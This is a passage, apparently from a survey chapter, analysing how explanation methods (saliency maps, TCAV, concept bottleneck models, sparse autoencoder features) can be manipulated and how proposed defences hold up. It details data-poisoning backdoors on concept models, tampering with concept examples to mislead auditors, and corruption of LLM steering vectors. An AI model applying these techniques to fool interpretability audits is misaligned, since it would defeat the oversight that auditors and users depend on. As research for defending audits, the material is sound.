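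SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies has a similar effect but takes 10 to 50 passes instead of one. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked both smoothed methods directly, as an adversary who knew of the defence would, both were much harder to manipulate, though not immune. SmoothGrad also resisted changes to the model. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, VGG19's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) fell by about 10 percentage points before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. But they had trained the network to falsify the plain gradient, and an owner who targeted SmoothGrad itself might lose less accuracy.

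Developers can instead reduce the model's curvature during training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this by keeping the weights small, replacing ReLU with softplus and penalising the second derivatives. The resulting maps were more resilient to random changes in the input, which is a weaker test than an optimised attack. Computing the second derivatives exactly is very slow, according to *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which proposes training the model to widen the gaps between feature scores. A tiny change can reverse the order of two features that score 0.50 and 0.49, but a larger one is needed if they score 0.60 and 0.40.

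Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predictions under attack, also affects its explanations. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives mathematically why this training concentrates gradient maps on fewer pixels. Heo and colleagues shifted the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 without losing its resistance to attacks on predictions, so a dishonest owner can still manipulate the explanations of such a model. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a model can rely on the wrong features even if its explanations stay stable under attack.

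In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) counter models that recognise artificial inputs by making the inputs more realistic. They train a generator on the model's training data and let LIME and SHAP draw their samples from it. Their tests assumed an adversary who could use the same generators to train the detector of artificial inputs. With two of the three generators, LIME identified the sensitive feature much more often in the data on defendants and loan applicants, but not in the data on communities. The community data contain many shares that must add up to one, a constraint that the generators probably miss and a detector can learn. The third generator made LIME easier to deceive. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, was already fairly robust without a generator.

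The auditor needs the training data for this defence, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to it. The new sampling hardly changed SHAP's explanations of models not designed to deceive, but it changed LIME's considerably. An auditor may not need to defeat the deception every time, because a few explanations that rank race as the most important feature would be enough to raise suspicion.

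Certified bounds don't depend on guessing what an adversary will try. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one for each pixel:

1. Compute the attribution for 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ.
2. In each copy, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if statistics show that it falls into the same group with a probability above τ. Otherwise give no verdict.

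A certified pixel then keeps its group for every change to the image whose length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9% and holds even if the adversary knows the procedure, but it applies to the smoothed map and not to the original one. It offers no protection against an owner who has altered the model.

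The certified radius is so small that, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can change by only 0.00026 in every value. The random changes that Ghorbani and colleagues used, 8 out of 255 in every value, would have a length of about 12 in an image this size, or 120 times the certified radius. Even so, for maps computed at the input, almost no pixels qualified under the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. LRP and RISE did best.

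Certified maps can also be useless. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, but their maps located the right object no better than chance. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier certificates for requiring heavily smoothed classifiers, which reduces accuracy, and for giving overly cautious guarantees. Their alternative guarantees stability only with a certain probability, but it works for any attribution method and needs little or no smoothing.

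### When two inputs should have the same explanation

All these results assume that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that researchers usually call two inputs similar if they look alike and receive the same predicted class. A small change to the input might lower the probability of "zebra" from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class, and a faithful explanation may have to change with the probability. Researchers using the usual measures would then mistake a weakness of the network for a weakness of the attribution method.

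They therefore require similar outputs as well. An input x̃ is similar to x if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F_y is the logit of the class predicted for x. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution of x and those of similar inputs, so lower is better. To produce similar inputs, they train a separate image generator for each image, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

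Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image collections. Under OSR, the methods ranked in the same order for both networks. Under an older measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples of the same predicted class, the order differed between the two networks. Integrated Gradients, for example, came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order under OSR as a sign that it measures the attribution method and not the network.

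This inference is open to doubt. The stability of a gradient depends on the curvature of the network, so a good measure could rank methods differently on different networks. A constant order could also merely reflect the scale of each method's attributions. OSR doesn't adjust for scale, so multiplying a method's attributions by ten makes its result ten times worse on any network. However, the older measure doesn't adjust for scale either, and its order did change.

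The experiments also allow large differences in output. Kiourti and colleagues illustrate their method with δ = 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.40, a larger change than in the zebra example. The printed formula for training the generator penalises images whose logit falls by less than δ and not those whose logit falls further, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

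Requiring similar outputs doesn't rule out the attacks either. Dombrowski and colleagues held the whole output nearly constant, so their manipulated images count as similar under the new definition too. OSR would probably miss them because it averages over generated images instead of searching for the worst one. It may reasonably measure how much explanations vary in ordinary use, but it doesn't test whether they resist deliberate manipulation.

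A model can produce the same output for two inputs for different reasons. The max function returns 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but a different feature determines the result at each point. An attribution that is the same at both points is stable because it ignores this difference. Kiourti and colleagues found a similar tension between robustness and faithfulness on real networks. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by their measure but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were less robust and more faithful.

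## Altering the examples that define a concept

Analysts usually compute a concept activation vector (CAV) from few concept examples. Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 images per concept on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. An analyst can compute the vector for "striped" once and then use it to explain predictions of zebras, tigers and every other class. Someone who alters the concept or non-concept examples can therefore change all of these explanations at once, without changing the model, the photographs it classifies or its predictions.

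### A vector that changes sides

Suppose a hidden layer has two activations, and the analyst computes the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the two sets. The concept examples average (2, 1) and the non-concept examples (0, 0), so

v = (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1).

If the gradient of the class logit is (1, −1), the sensitivity S is 2 − 1 = 1, and the concept counts towards the class. An adversary now replaces the non-concept examples with others that average (1.5, −1). The result is

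v = (2, 1) − (1.5, −1) = (0.5, 2),

S = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so S changes sign for all of them. The TCAV score, the share of images with a positive S, falls from 1 to 0. The concept now appears to count against the class, although the model and the concept examples have not changed.

The usual checks would not reveal this. The distance between the two averages shrinks only from 2.24 to 2.06. If the activations in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best linear classifier separates the groups with 87% accuracy before the change and 85% after it. A score of 0 in every run also passes the t-test easily. A smooth score doesn't help either, since the α-TCAV of Schnoor and colleagues, with α = 4, falls from above 0.99 to below 0.01 because neither sensitivity is close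 to zero.

An adversary who controls only a share p of the non-concept examples can move their average to p × (1.5, −1), which gives S = 1 − 2.5p. S becomes negative once p exceeds 40%. Moving each altered example twice as far lowers this threshold to 20% but makes the altered examples easier to spot.

### Small changes to the concept images

Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the concept images instead. In their threat model, the adversary can read and change these images before or after the analyst collects them. The adversary also has a copy of the model or a similar one, but doesn't need to know which concept method the analyst uses. To keep the changes hard to see, the adversary may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversary might want to discredit a sound model. Users may stop trusting a stop-sign classifier,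 for example, if "red" no longer seems to matter to it or "blue sky" starts to.

For each concept image x, the attack looks for a change δ within the limit that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖,

where f gives the activations in the chosen layer and μ is the average activation that the adversary wants to imitate. To make the concept look unimportant, the adversary uses the average of 1,000 random photographs as μ. To make it look like a different concept, the adversary uses that concept's average. The program takes 20 small steps that reduce the distance and keeps every pixel within the limit.

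Moving the concept average straight towards the non-concept average would shorten the vector without changing its direction. But as the difference between the sets shrinks, the vector's direction depends more on whatever else distinguishes the altered images, which may include traces of the attack.

In the main experiment, Brown and Kvinge altered 40 images of striped textures and tested whether stripes still seemed to matter to GoogLeNet for the class "zebra". They repeated the test with 70 separate sets of 50 random photographs so that the result would not depend on one choice of photographs. Their score, the average of S, ranged across layers from 0.66 to 0.90 before the attack and from 0.17 to 0.44 after it. When they compared concepts directly, "dotted" appeared far more important for zebras than "striped" after the attack.

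They also made irrelevant concepts look important. They altered photographs of corgis and dumbbells, and images of bubbly textures, so that their activations moved towards the average for honeycombed textures. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb" in all six layers shown. An analyst who trusted these scores would conclude that the network uses corgi-like features to help recognise honeycombs.

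The strength of the attack varied with the class, the concept and the layer. For the class "green snake", the score for "scaly" fell only slightly in one layer but much further in the next one tested. Attacks designed for one layer often worked in others too.

The altered images also affected explanations of networks that the adversary had not used. Brown and Kvinge made the changes with GoogLeNet and then computed scores for MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, and for a vision transformer. The score for stripes fell substantially in every layer they examined except one block of the transformer. For MobileNetV2, they examined only the three layers that had responded to stripes before the attack. An earlier version of the paper, with a pixel limit of 4 instead of 8, reported weaker transfer to ResNet-18, where the attack worked in the first of four blocks, worked less well in the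 third, and failed in the second and fourth. An adversary without access to the model therefore can't count on success in a particular layer.

### The effect on feature visualisations

The same altered images also disrupted faceted feature visualisation, which shows what a neuron responds to by generating an image that activates it strongly. The method uses a CAV to steer the image towards a concept such as "striped". Brown and Kvinge generated such images for 1,760 units in four layers of GoogLeNet. They compared the results using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which uses another network to measure how much two collections of images differ. The table gives the distances from two runs with different sets of unaltered examples.

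| Visualisations compared with the unaltered runs | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| The other unaltered run | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No concept used | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Concept images with random noise | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Concept images altered by the attack | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The attack changed the visualisations about five times as much as using different examples did. But random noise had almost as large an effect, and the visualisations made with noise and with the attack were only 0.36 apart. This experiment is good evidence that the method is fragile, but weaker evidence that the attack does much more than noise. Brown and Kvinge report that noise also affects TCAV scores, but noise has no target, so it is less likely to explain the corgi result.

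### The arbitrary choice of non-concept examples

Brown and Kvinge left attacks on the non-concept examples for later work. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV can depend strongly on these examples, although the choice of examples is rather arbitrary. People can check whether an image shows stripes, but they have no agreed standard for what a set of "non-striped" images should contain. Brown and Kvinge used random photographs, whereas Schnoor and colleagues used pure noise as the contrast to "blue" in one experiment. An adversary may therefore be able to manipulate a CAV without altering any pixels, just by choosing which photographs count as random, and the choice would look legitimate.

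To find out how bad the effect could be, Schnoor and colleagues manipulated the vector directly in the hidden layer. For each class, the adversary picks the sign of S to avoid, and an optimiser searches for a vector that gives that sign to as few of the class's images as possible. The number of such images changes in jumps, so they replaced the count with a smooth function that an optimiser can minimise. They demonstrated the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. By choosing different signs for three classes, they shifted the distributions of S and thus the TCAV scores.

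They describe this as a worst case. It establishes that a harmful vector exists, but not that an adversary could find images that produce it. When the CAV is a difference of averages, an adversary who wants the direction v needs non-concept images that average

m_N = m_C − c·v,

where m_C is the average of the concept examples and c can be any positive number. This can be impossible for some values of c. After a ReLU step no activation is negative, so no images could average (1.5, −1) as in the two-activation example. But with c = ½ the required average is (1.75, 0), which is possible in principle and gives the vector (0.25, 1), with the same harmful direction as before. In a real layer with thousands of activations, finding suitable photographs may be much harder. Schnoor and colleagues did not attempt it, and they leave a general study of the robustness of CAVs to future work.

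### How many examples an adversary must alter

Brown and Kvinge altered every concept image, but some explanations are vulnerable to much smaller changes. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) attacked methods that label single neurons according to the images that activate them. They could change the labels of more than 80% of the neurons by altering fewer than 10% of the images. One neuron's label changed from "buses" to "beds". Their optimisation targets one neuron at a time, so the 80% is probably the success rate of separate attacks, not the effect of a single altered set of images. Even random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed up to 28% of the labels in the deeper layers.

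These methods are sensitive to a few images because they label a neuron by its strongest activations. One of them considers only the top 0.5% of activation values. A CAV computed from averages weights all the examples equally, so it should be harder to change by altering only a few.

Experiments on language models support this. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied vectors computed, like PatternCAV, as a difference between average activations. Each vector represents a behaviour such as seeking power, and adding it to the activations makes the model favour answers that show this behaviour. The researchers computed the vectors from 800 pairs of responses and corrupted up to 40% of them. Steering mostly still worked with 10–20% of the pairs corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

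The kind of corruption also mattered. Swapping the labels of a share p of the pairs gives, on average,

v′ = (1 − 2p)(m_C − m_N).

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its length but doesn't change its direction. Consistent with this, Anderson and colleagues found that swaps shortened the vectors much more than they turned them. A shorter vector weakens steering but should matter less for a TCAV score, which depends only on the direction. Replacing examples with ones that show a different behaviour did more harm, because it turned the vector and made the model more likely to show the other behaviour.

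### Defences

Researchers have proposed several ways to make CAVs more reliable, most of which address random variation. They have not tested any of them against an adversary who knows the defence and tries to get around it.

Soni and colleagues proposed adversarially trained CAVs in 2020. Their method first changes every concept and random example slightly to raise the score of the class the network predicts for it, which is meant to move the two groups further apart. It then averages the vectors from several linear classifiers. On the VGG16 network, a vector for "fins" retrieved 77% of the shark photographs, compared with 18% for an ordinary CAV. For "tail", the standard deviation across random seeds fell from 21 to 6 percentage points.

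They also tested the vectors on adversarial images, but altered only the images to be explained, not the concept examples. As the perturbations grew, the images moved away from the new vectors more slowly than from ordinary ones. This is little evidence about altered concept examples, because the method would start from those and could make a false vector more stable. Kim and colleagues likewise tested TCAV on images altered so that a network misclassified them as zebras. The scores for these images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, and they suggest this difference could be used to detect such images. Detection would work only if the concept examples were trustworthy.

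The standard precaution is to repeat the calculation with many random sets, but Brown and Kvinge's attack succeeded despite 70 such runs, all of which used the same altered concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau also hold the concept examples fixed in their analysis, so their proof that more random examples stabilise the vector doesn't address tampering with the concept examples. Repetition also fails if the adversary controls the collection from which the random sets come, because every set contains the same bias. An analyst who draws the random sets from a trusted source would prevent this attack, but not tampering with the concept examples.

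Checking whether layers agree also gives weak protection. Attacks designed for one layer often worked in others, and the corgi images raised the scores in every layer shown, so an analyst could mistake the agreement for confirmation. The check might catch attacks that work in only some layers, but CAVs trained on unaltered examples also disagree across layers fairly often. An informed adversary could also optimise the images for several layers at once.

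Visualizing the vector is no more reliable. Kim and colleagues had used DeepDream, which generates an image that matches a given direction in the network, to confirm that a CAV represents its concept. In a small test, Brown and Kvinge applied it to attacked vectors for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly". The images had odd colours but still resembled the concepts, even though the attack was not designed to pass this check.

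Robust averages come closer to defending against deliberate changes. Anderson and colleagues used one by Lee and Valiant, which finds the centre of the data, gives less weight to points far from it and then averages again. It removed most of the damage from corrupted examples and had almost no effect on clean ones. It was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, and most of the other robust averages they tried did not help. They tested the method on steering instead of TCAV scores, and they did not design the corrupted examples to evade it. Robust averages also rely on most examples being clean. If an adversary moves all 40 concept images in the same direction, their centre moves too, and none of the images becomes an outlier.

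One defence is to curate example sets and sign them digitally, so that an analyst can verify that nobody has changed a file since its owner signed it. But a signature can't reveal changes made before signing, which Brown and Kvinge's threat model allows. Checking the images by eye wouldn't reveal them either. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who uses images supplied by the developer to look for neurons that respond to particular skin colours. A developer with a biased model would have a reason to supply altered images, and a signature would only confirm that they came from the developer.

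The auditor would do better to collect both sets independently and keep them secret until after the audit. A few dozen photographs of stripes are easy to collect, but for signs of disease the auditor would need experts to label the images. Comparing the resulting vector with the developer's would not show whether the developer had cheated. The honest and manipulated vectors in the two-activation example have a cosine similarity of 0.65, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that honest vectors from two image collections can be even less similar.

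## Attacks on models with built-in or learned concepts, and how well defences work

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores its named concepts for each input, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same with its features. Neither needs example images to explain a prediction, so an adversary cannot manipulate the explanation by swapping them. The adversary can still alter the input or the data from which the model learned its concepts.

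### Changing the concepts but not the class

Most adversarial images make a classifier predict the wrong class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied attacks that change the concepts meant to explain a prediction without changing the predicted class. In their example, a knee X-ray keeps its arthritis grade while the score for bone spurs rises sharply. A doctor who trusts the concepts might then treat a problem the patient doesn't have.

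With g as the concept stage and f as the class stage, the attack looks for a change δ to the image x that does the following:

maximise G(g(x), g(x + δ))

subject to argmax f(g(x + δ)) = argmax f(g(x)) and |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

G measures how far the concepts have moved in the direction the adversary wants, and ε limits the change to each pixel. The attack has three versions: erasure pushes the score of a present concept below the threshold for "present", introduction raises the scores of absent concepts above it, and confounding does both.

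The predicted class can stay the same after such changes because different concept scores can lead to the same output. In the simplified gull model used earlier, both logits include the score for "grey back", and each adds three times the score for its own leg colour. If the scores are 0.9 for "grey back", 0.9 for "pink legs" and 0.1 for "yellow legs", the probability of "herring gull" is 0.92. Lowering "grey back" to 0.2 reduces both logits by the same amount, so the probability doesn't change. If the adversary instead lowers "pink legs" to 0.4 and raises "yellow legs" to 0.3, the model still predicts "herring gull", with a probability of 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, however, neither leg colour now counts as present.

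The altered scores describe the bird incorrectly, but they remain faithful to the model's last step because the model did compute the class from them. A test that only compares the concepts with the output would therefore miss the attack.

Sinha and colleagues used three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, the bird photographs with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with 10 numerical concepts. They drew 500 test images from each and skipped those that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, a concept counted as removed if its value changed by more than 2. "Hybrid" training updates only the concept stage for the first half of training and both stages for the second.

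| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, with the defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with the defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Image perturbations that did not target the concepts removed at most 4% of them, so the damage comes from the targeting and not from perturbation alone.

Joint training was the most vulnerable to erasure. Sinha and colleagues suspect that jointly trained concepts pick up accidental correlations with the class, which fits the evidence on leakage. But on bird photographs, the attack that introduced new concepts added 33% to the original number in the joint model and 30% in the sequential one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the X-rays, the sequential model was more vulnerable to confounding, which moved its average concept by 1.06, compared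 with 0.57 in the joint model.

For yes-or-no concepts, Sinha and colleagues measured confounding with the Jaccard index, the number of concepts that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 30 concepts each, with 10 in common, score 10/50, or 0.2. The joint bird model also averaged 0.2 when they compared its concepts before and after the attack.

The attack may look stronger in the bird experiment than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the pixel limit was 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's formula implies, this is more than six times the limit Brown and Kvinge set for their concept images, and people might notice such a change. Second, the joint model got 13% of the bird concepts wrong before any attack, compared with about 3% for Koh and colleagues' models.

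### What adversarial training recovered

The defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), trains the model on altered images. For each training image, the program searches for a small change that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible. The model then learns to predict the correct concepts for the altered image too:

loss = γ × class error + λ × concept error + α × concept error on the altered image.

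Sinha and colleagues reason that a dataset shows black wings on only some sizes and shapes of bird, and that an adversary can exploit the missing combinations. The altered images supply some of these combinations. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) similarly argues that the concept space is even sparser than the input space and therefore more exposed to attack.

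With hybrid training, RCL cut the success rate of erasure attacks to 18% on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on X-rays. However, the defended bird model misclassified 28% of unaltered photographs, compared with 19% for the undefended joint model, and its concept error rose from 13% to 18%. On the X-rays, the grading error rose from 0.38 to 0.45, but the concept error fell from 0.58 to 0.53. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the undefended bird model.

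The test of RCL is fairly demanding, since the attacks had full access to the defended models and used their gradients. Under confounding, the average X-ray concept moved by only 0.0019 in the defended hybrid model, whereas perturbations not aimed at the concepts had moved it by 0.21 in the undefended joint model. This small change needs checking. The defended model may be that stable, or its gradients may have stopped pointing towards the harmful changes, in which case an attack that doesn't use gradients could still find them.

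### Patterns planted in the training data

An adversary with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model predict a chosen class whenever a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built triggers from concept values instead of pixels. In a small share of the training examples, the adversary changes some of the concept labels and replaces the class label with the chosen class, but leaves the images unchanged. The basic attack is called CAT. A variant, CAT+, selects concept values by their statistical association with the chosen class.

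The experiments used bird photographs with 116 concepts, 20 of them in the trigger, and animal photographs with 85 concepts, 17 in the trigger. All figures in the table are percentages, with CAT first and CAT+ second.

| Data | Training examples altered | Accuracy without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | none | 80.7 | – |
| | 2 | 80.4, 80.3 | 24, 78 |
| | 5 | 78.2, 78.8 | 36, 88 |
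| | 10 | 75.0, 75.5 | 59, 93 |
| Animals | none | 84.7 | – |
| | 2 | 83.0, 82.9 | 31, 25 |
| | 5 | 80.9, 80.6 | 50, 45 |
| | 10 | 76.1, 77.0 | 65, 65 |

On birds, CAT+ succeeded 78% of the time after altering only 2% of the examples, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point. It did not have this advantage on animals. Altering 10% of the examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, which an owner who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice. Success also depended heavily on the chosen class, and for some bird species the attack had almost no effect.

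These success rates measure only the second stage of the model, because Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the predicted concept scores. A real adversary can usually supply only an image, and that image would have to make the first stage predict the whole trigger. They acknowledge this and leave the construction of such images mostly to future work. The erasure results suggest that such images might be possible, but the erasure attack targeted one concept at a time, while a trigger fixes 17 or 20 values at once.

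They also asked three computer vision experts to spot the tampering by looking at the concepts of 30 tampered and 30 clean examples. The experts' F1 scores, which combine the share of tampered examples found with the share of flagged examples that were tampered with, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. GPT-4's vision model scored 0.61 to 0.65 in three trials. Calling every example tampered would score 0.67, so neither the experts nor the model clearly did better than that.

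With this kind of backdoor, the trigger appears in the explanation, because it is part of the concept scores the model used. But datasets with a hundred concepts contain many labelling errors, so a reader can't tell which odd combinations of concepts matter. The explanation therefore fails to reveal the fault, even though it accurately shows how the model got from concept scores to its prediction.

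### ConceptGuard and the reach of its guarantee

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding the Gate*, propose a defence against these backdoors called ConceptGuard:

1. Sort the concepts into groups according to the similarity of their descriptions.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group.
3. Let the classifiers vote on the class.

If the concepts of a trigger end up in different groups, each classifier receives only part of the pattern, which should make the hidden rule harder to learn. With four groups for birds and 5% of the examples altered, the success rate of CAT fell from 45% to 12% and that of CAT+ from 90% to 17%. With six groups for animals, CAT fell from 48% to 14% and CAT+ from 64% to 9%. Voting did not reduce accuracy. On birds without any tampering, accuracy was 83.0% with voting and 81.7% with a single classifier.

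ConceptGuard also comes with a proof. Let N_y be the number of votes for the winning class y and N_l the number for another class l. The trigger can't change the result if its size is at most

½ × [N_y − max over l ≠ y of (N_l + t_l)],

where t_l is 1 if a tie between the two classes would go to l, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that each concept belongs to one group, so each trigger concept can corrupt at most one classifier, and a corrupted classifier can take one vote from y and give it to l.

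With four groups, even a unanimous vote guarantees safety only against triggers of up to two concepts, or one if the tie rule favours another class. With six groups, the limit is three concepts, or two under that tie rule. The triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17 concepts, so the proof covers none of those attacks. The evidence that ConceptGuard greatly reduced them is only experimental.

The proof also assumes that a classifier is unaffected if its group contains no trigger concept. But the attack changes class labels too, and every classifier is trained on them. The proof can therefore guarantee at most the same prediction as a model trained on the same wrong labels without the trigger. In the bird experiment, the attack on the training data lowered each of the four classifiers' accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 points.

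The protection also varied across experiments. With five groups instead of six, CAT+ succeeded on 68% of the animals, slightly more than without the defence. With four groups, CAT succeeded on 49%, compared with 48% without the defence. On the bird data, a trigger of 23 concepts did slightly better against ConceptGuard than against an ordinary model at two of the three levels of tampering. A defender has to choose the number of groups without knowing which attack to expect, so the results for the best choice overstate the protection.

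The voting design also limits users' ability to correct concepts, one of the main attractions of a bottleneck. Each concept influences only one classifier, so a birdwatcher who corrects the leg colour can change at most one of the four votes. Correcting several related concepts may not help, because similar concepts tend to be grouped under the same classifier.

### The distance reported for SPECTRA

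*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) considers an adversary who changes the concepts to change the class. Its proposed defence, SPECTRA, trains the model to keep each example's concept scores far from the boundaries between classes. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the smallest change needed for a successful attack from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the original. The experiment covered 15 bird species and 312 concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1.

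A distance of 4,200 can't exist in that space. The two concept vectors that are furthest apart are one of all 0s and one of all 1s, and the distance between them is √312, or about 17.7. The smallest successful attack can't be larger than this either, because an adversary can always change the prediction by replacing one bird's concept scores with those of a bird that the model assigns to another species. The only exception is a model that gives the same answer for every bird, and such a model could not reach the 61.6% accuracy that the paper reports alongside the figure.

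The number must therefore measure something else. For a classifier that computes each class logit as a weighted sum of the concepts, Sridhar starts from the distance between a concept vector c and the boundary between the classes y and t:

distance = [(w_y − w_t) · c + b_y − b_t] / ‖w_y − w_t‖,

where w and b are the weights and constants of the two classes. This formula ignores the limits of 0 and 1. The paper's algorithm normally returns the result of a second formula, which considers all classes at once and makes every other class tie just below the target. That can require a much larger change than altering the prediction does.

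A model with two concepts and three classes illustrates the difference. Let the logits be

A = 2·c1, B = 1, C = 0.001·c2.

At c = (1, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the prediction is A. Lowering c1 by slightly more than 0.5 changes the prediction to B, but making all three classes tie requires raising c2 to 1,000. If training shrinks the last weight further, the distance to that tie grows without limit, while the attack through c1 stays just as easy. This may explain the figure of 4,200, though the paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm it.

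The accuracy in the abstract also belongs to a different model. The table gives some of the settings that Sridhar tested.

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy (%) | Reported size of the smallest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9 | 49,129,937 |

The loss of about two points corresponds to a distance of 14.30, and the loss of more than ten points to a distance of 4,249.58. Even 14.30 is hard to believe for a smallest attack, since it would mean switching about 204 of the 312 concepts fully between absent and present. By comparison, the ideal concept vectors of two species that differ in 50 concepts are only about 7 apart.

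A user of the model also needs to know how much an adversary must change the photograph. Sridhar connects the two with the inequality

‖δ_x‖ ≥ ‖δ_c‖ / L,

where δ_x is the change to the pixels, δ_c the resulting change to the concepts, and L the largest factor by which the concept stage can amplify a change. The inequality is correct, but it gives no protection if L is large. With L = 1,000, even the maximum possible change of 17.7 in the concepts could require a change of only 0.018 in the image.

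The direct evidence is two photographs of albatrosses, one altered by an optimised attack and the other by noise. Both alterations changed the undefended model's prediction, and neither changed the defended model's. Two photographs can't establish a success rate. The paper doesn't include a fair test, which would optimise the pixels against the defended model itself, with full knowledge of the defence, and report the share of test images on which the attack succeeds.

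Even if SPECTRA worked, it would not protect the explanation. It is meant to make the predicted class insensitive to changes in the concepts, but the attacks of Sinha and colleagues rely on this insensitivity, because they change the concepts while keeping the class fixed. A successful defence of the class could therefore make it easier to erase and introduce concepts.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports a related trade-off in experiments that applied a strong standard attack to a bottleneck model and an ordinary classifier, using generated bird images. The bottleneck model was more robust when the attack changed the image generator's internal code, but less robust when it changed the concepts. Averaging predictions over random changes gave the bottleneck model no advantage in either case. Earlier studies disagreed on whether bottlenecks make a classifier more robust, perhaps partly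 because they altered different things.

### How stable sparse autoencoder features are

For SAEs, researchers have mainly measured how much a small change to the text changes the explanation. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used two language models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with an SAE of about 131,000 features on one of its later layers. They changed a single token (a word or part of a word) and measured the overlap between the most active features before and after, as Ghorbani and colleagues had done for the top-ranked pixels.

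The original text has an overlap of 100% with itself. After an optimised replacement of one token, these percentages remained on average:

| Text | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about art | 15 | 20 |
| News headlines | 22 | 26 |

A later version of the study added film reviews and a set of harmful requests, and found that about 20 to 30% of the features remained.

The language models themselves seemed to change far less. Li and colleagues asked each model what the sentence was about, before and after the replacement. GPT-4.1-mini compared the answers and found no notable difference in 95 to 100% of cases. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a layer, also indicated that the model's own activations had barely changed.

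It was harder to make the features resemble those of a chosen, unrelated text. Such pairs of texts already shared about a third of their features, and replacing one token raised this to only about 40%, if the reported increases are relative to the starting value. Single features were easier to control. Replacing one token switched off 85 to 92% of the targeted features active only in the original text, and switched on 57 to 64% of those active only in the unrelated text. The features least active in the original text never switched on, probably because many of them don't respond to any input.

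As a comparison, Li and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, which lowered the overlap by about 30%. Ordinary rewording therefore changes a substantial part of the explanation, though an optimised token changes more than twice as much. But unlike the synonyms, the optimised tokens were often strange in context, such as names from computer code. Random tokens would have been a better control, because they would separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of inserting any odd word.

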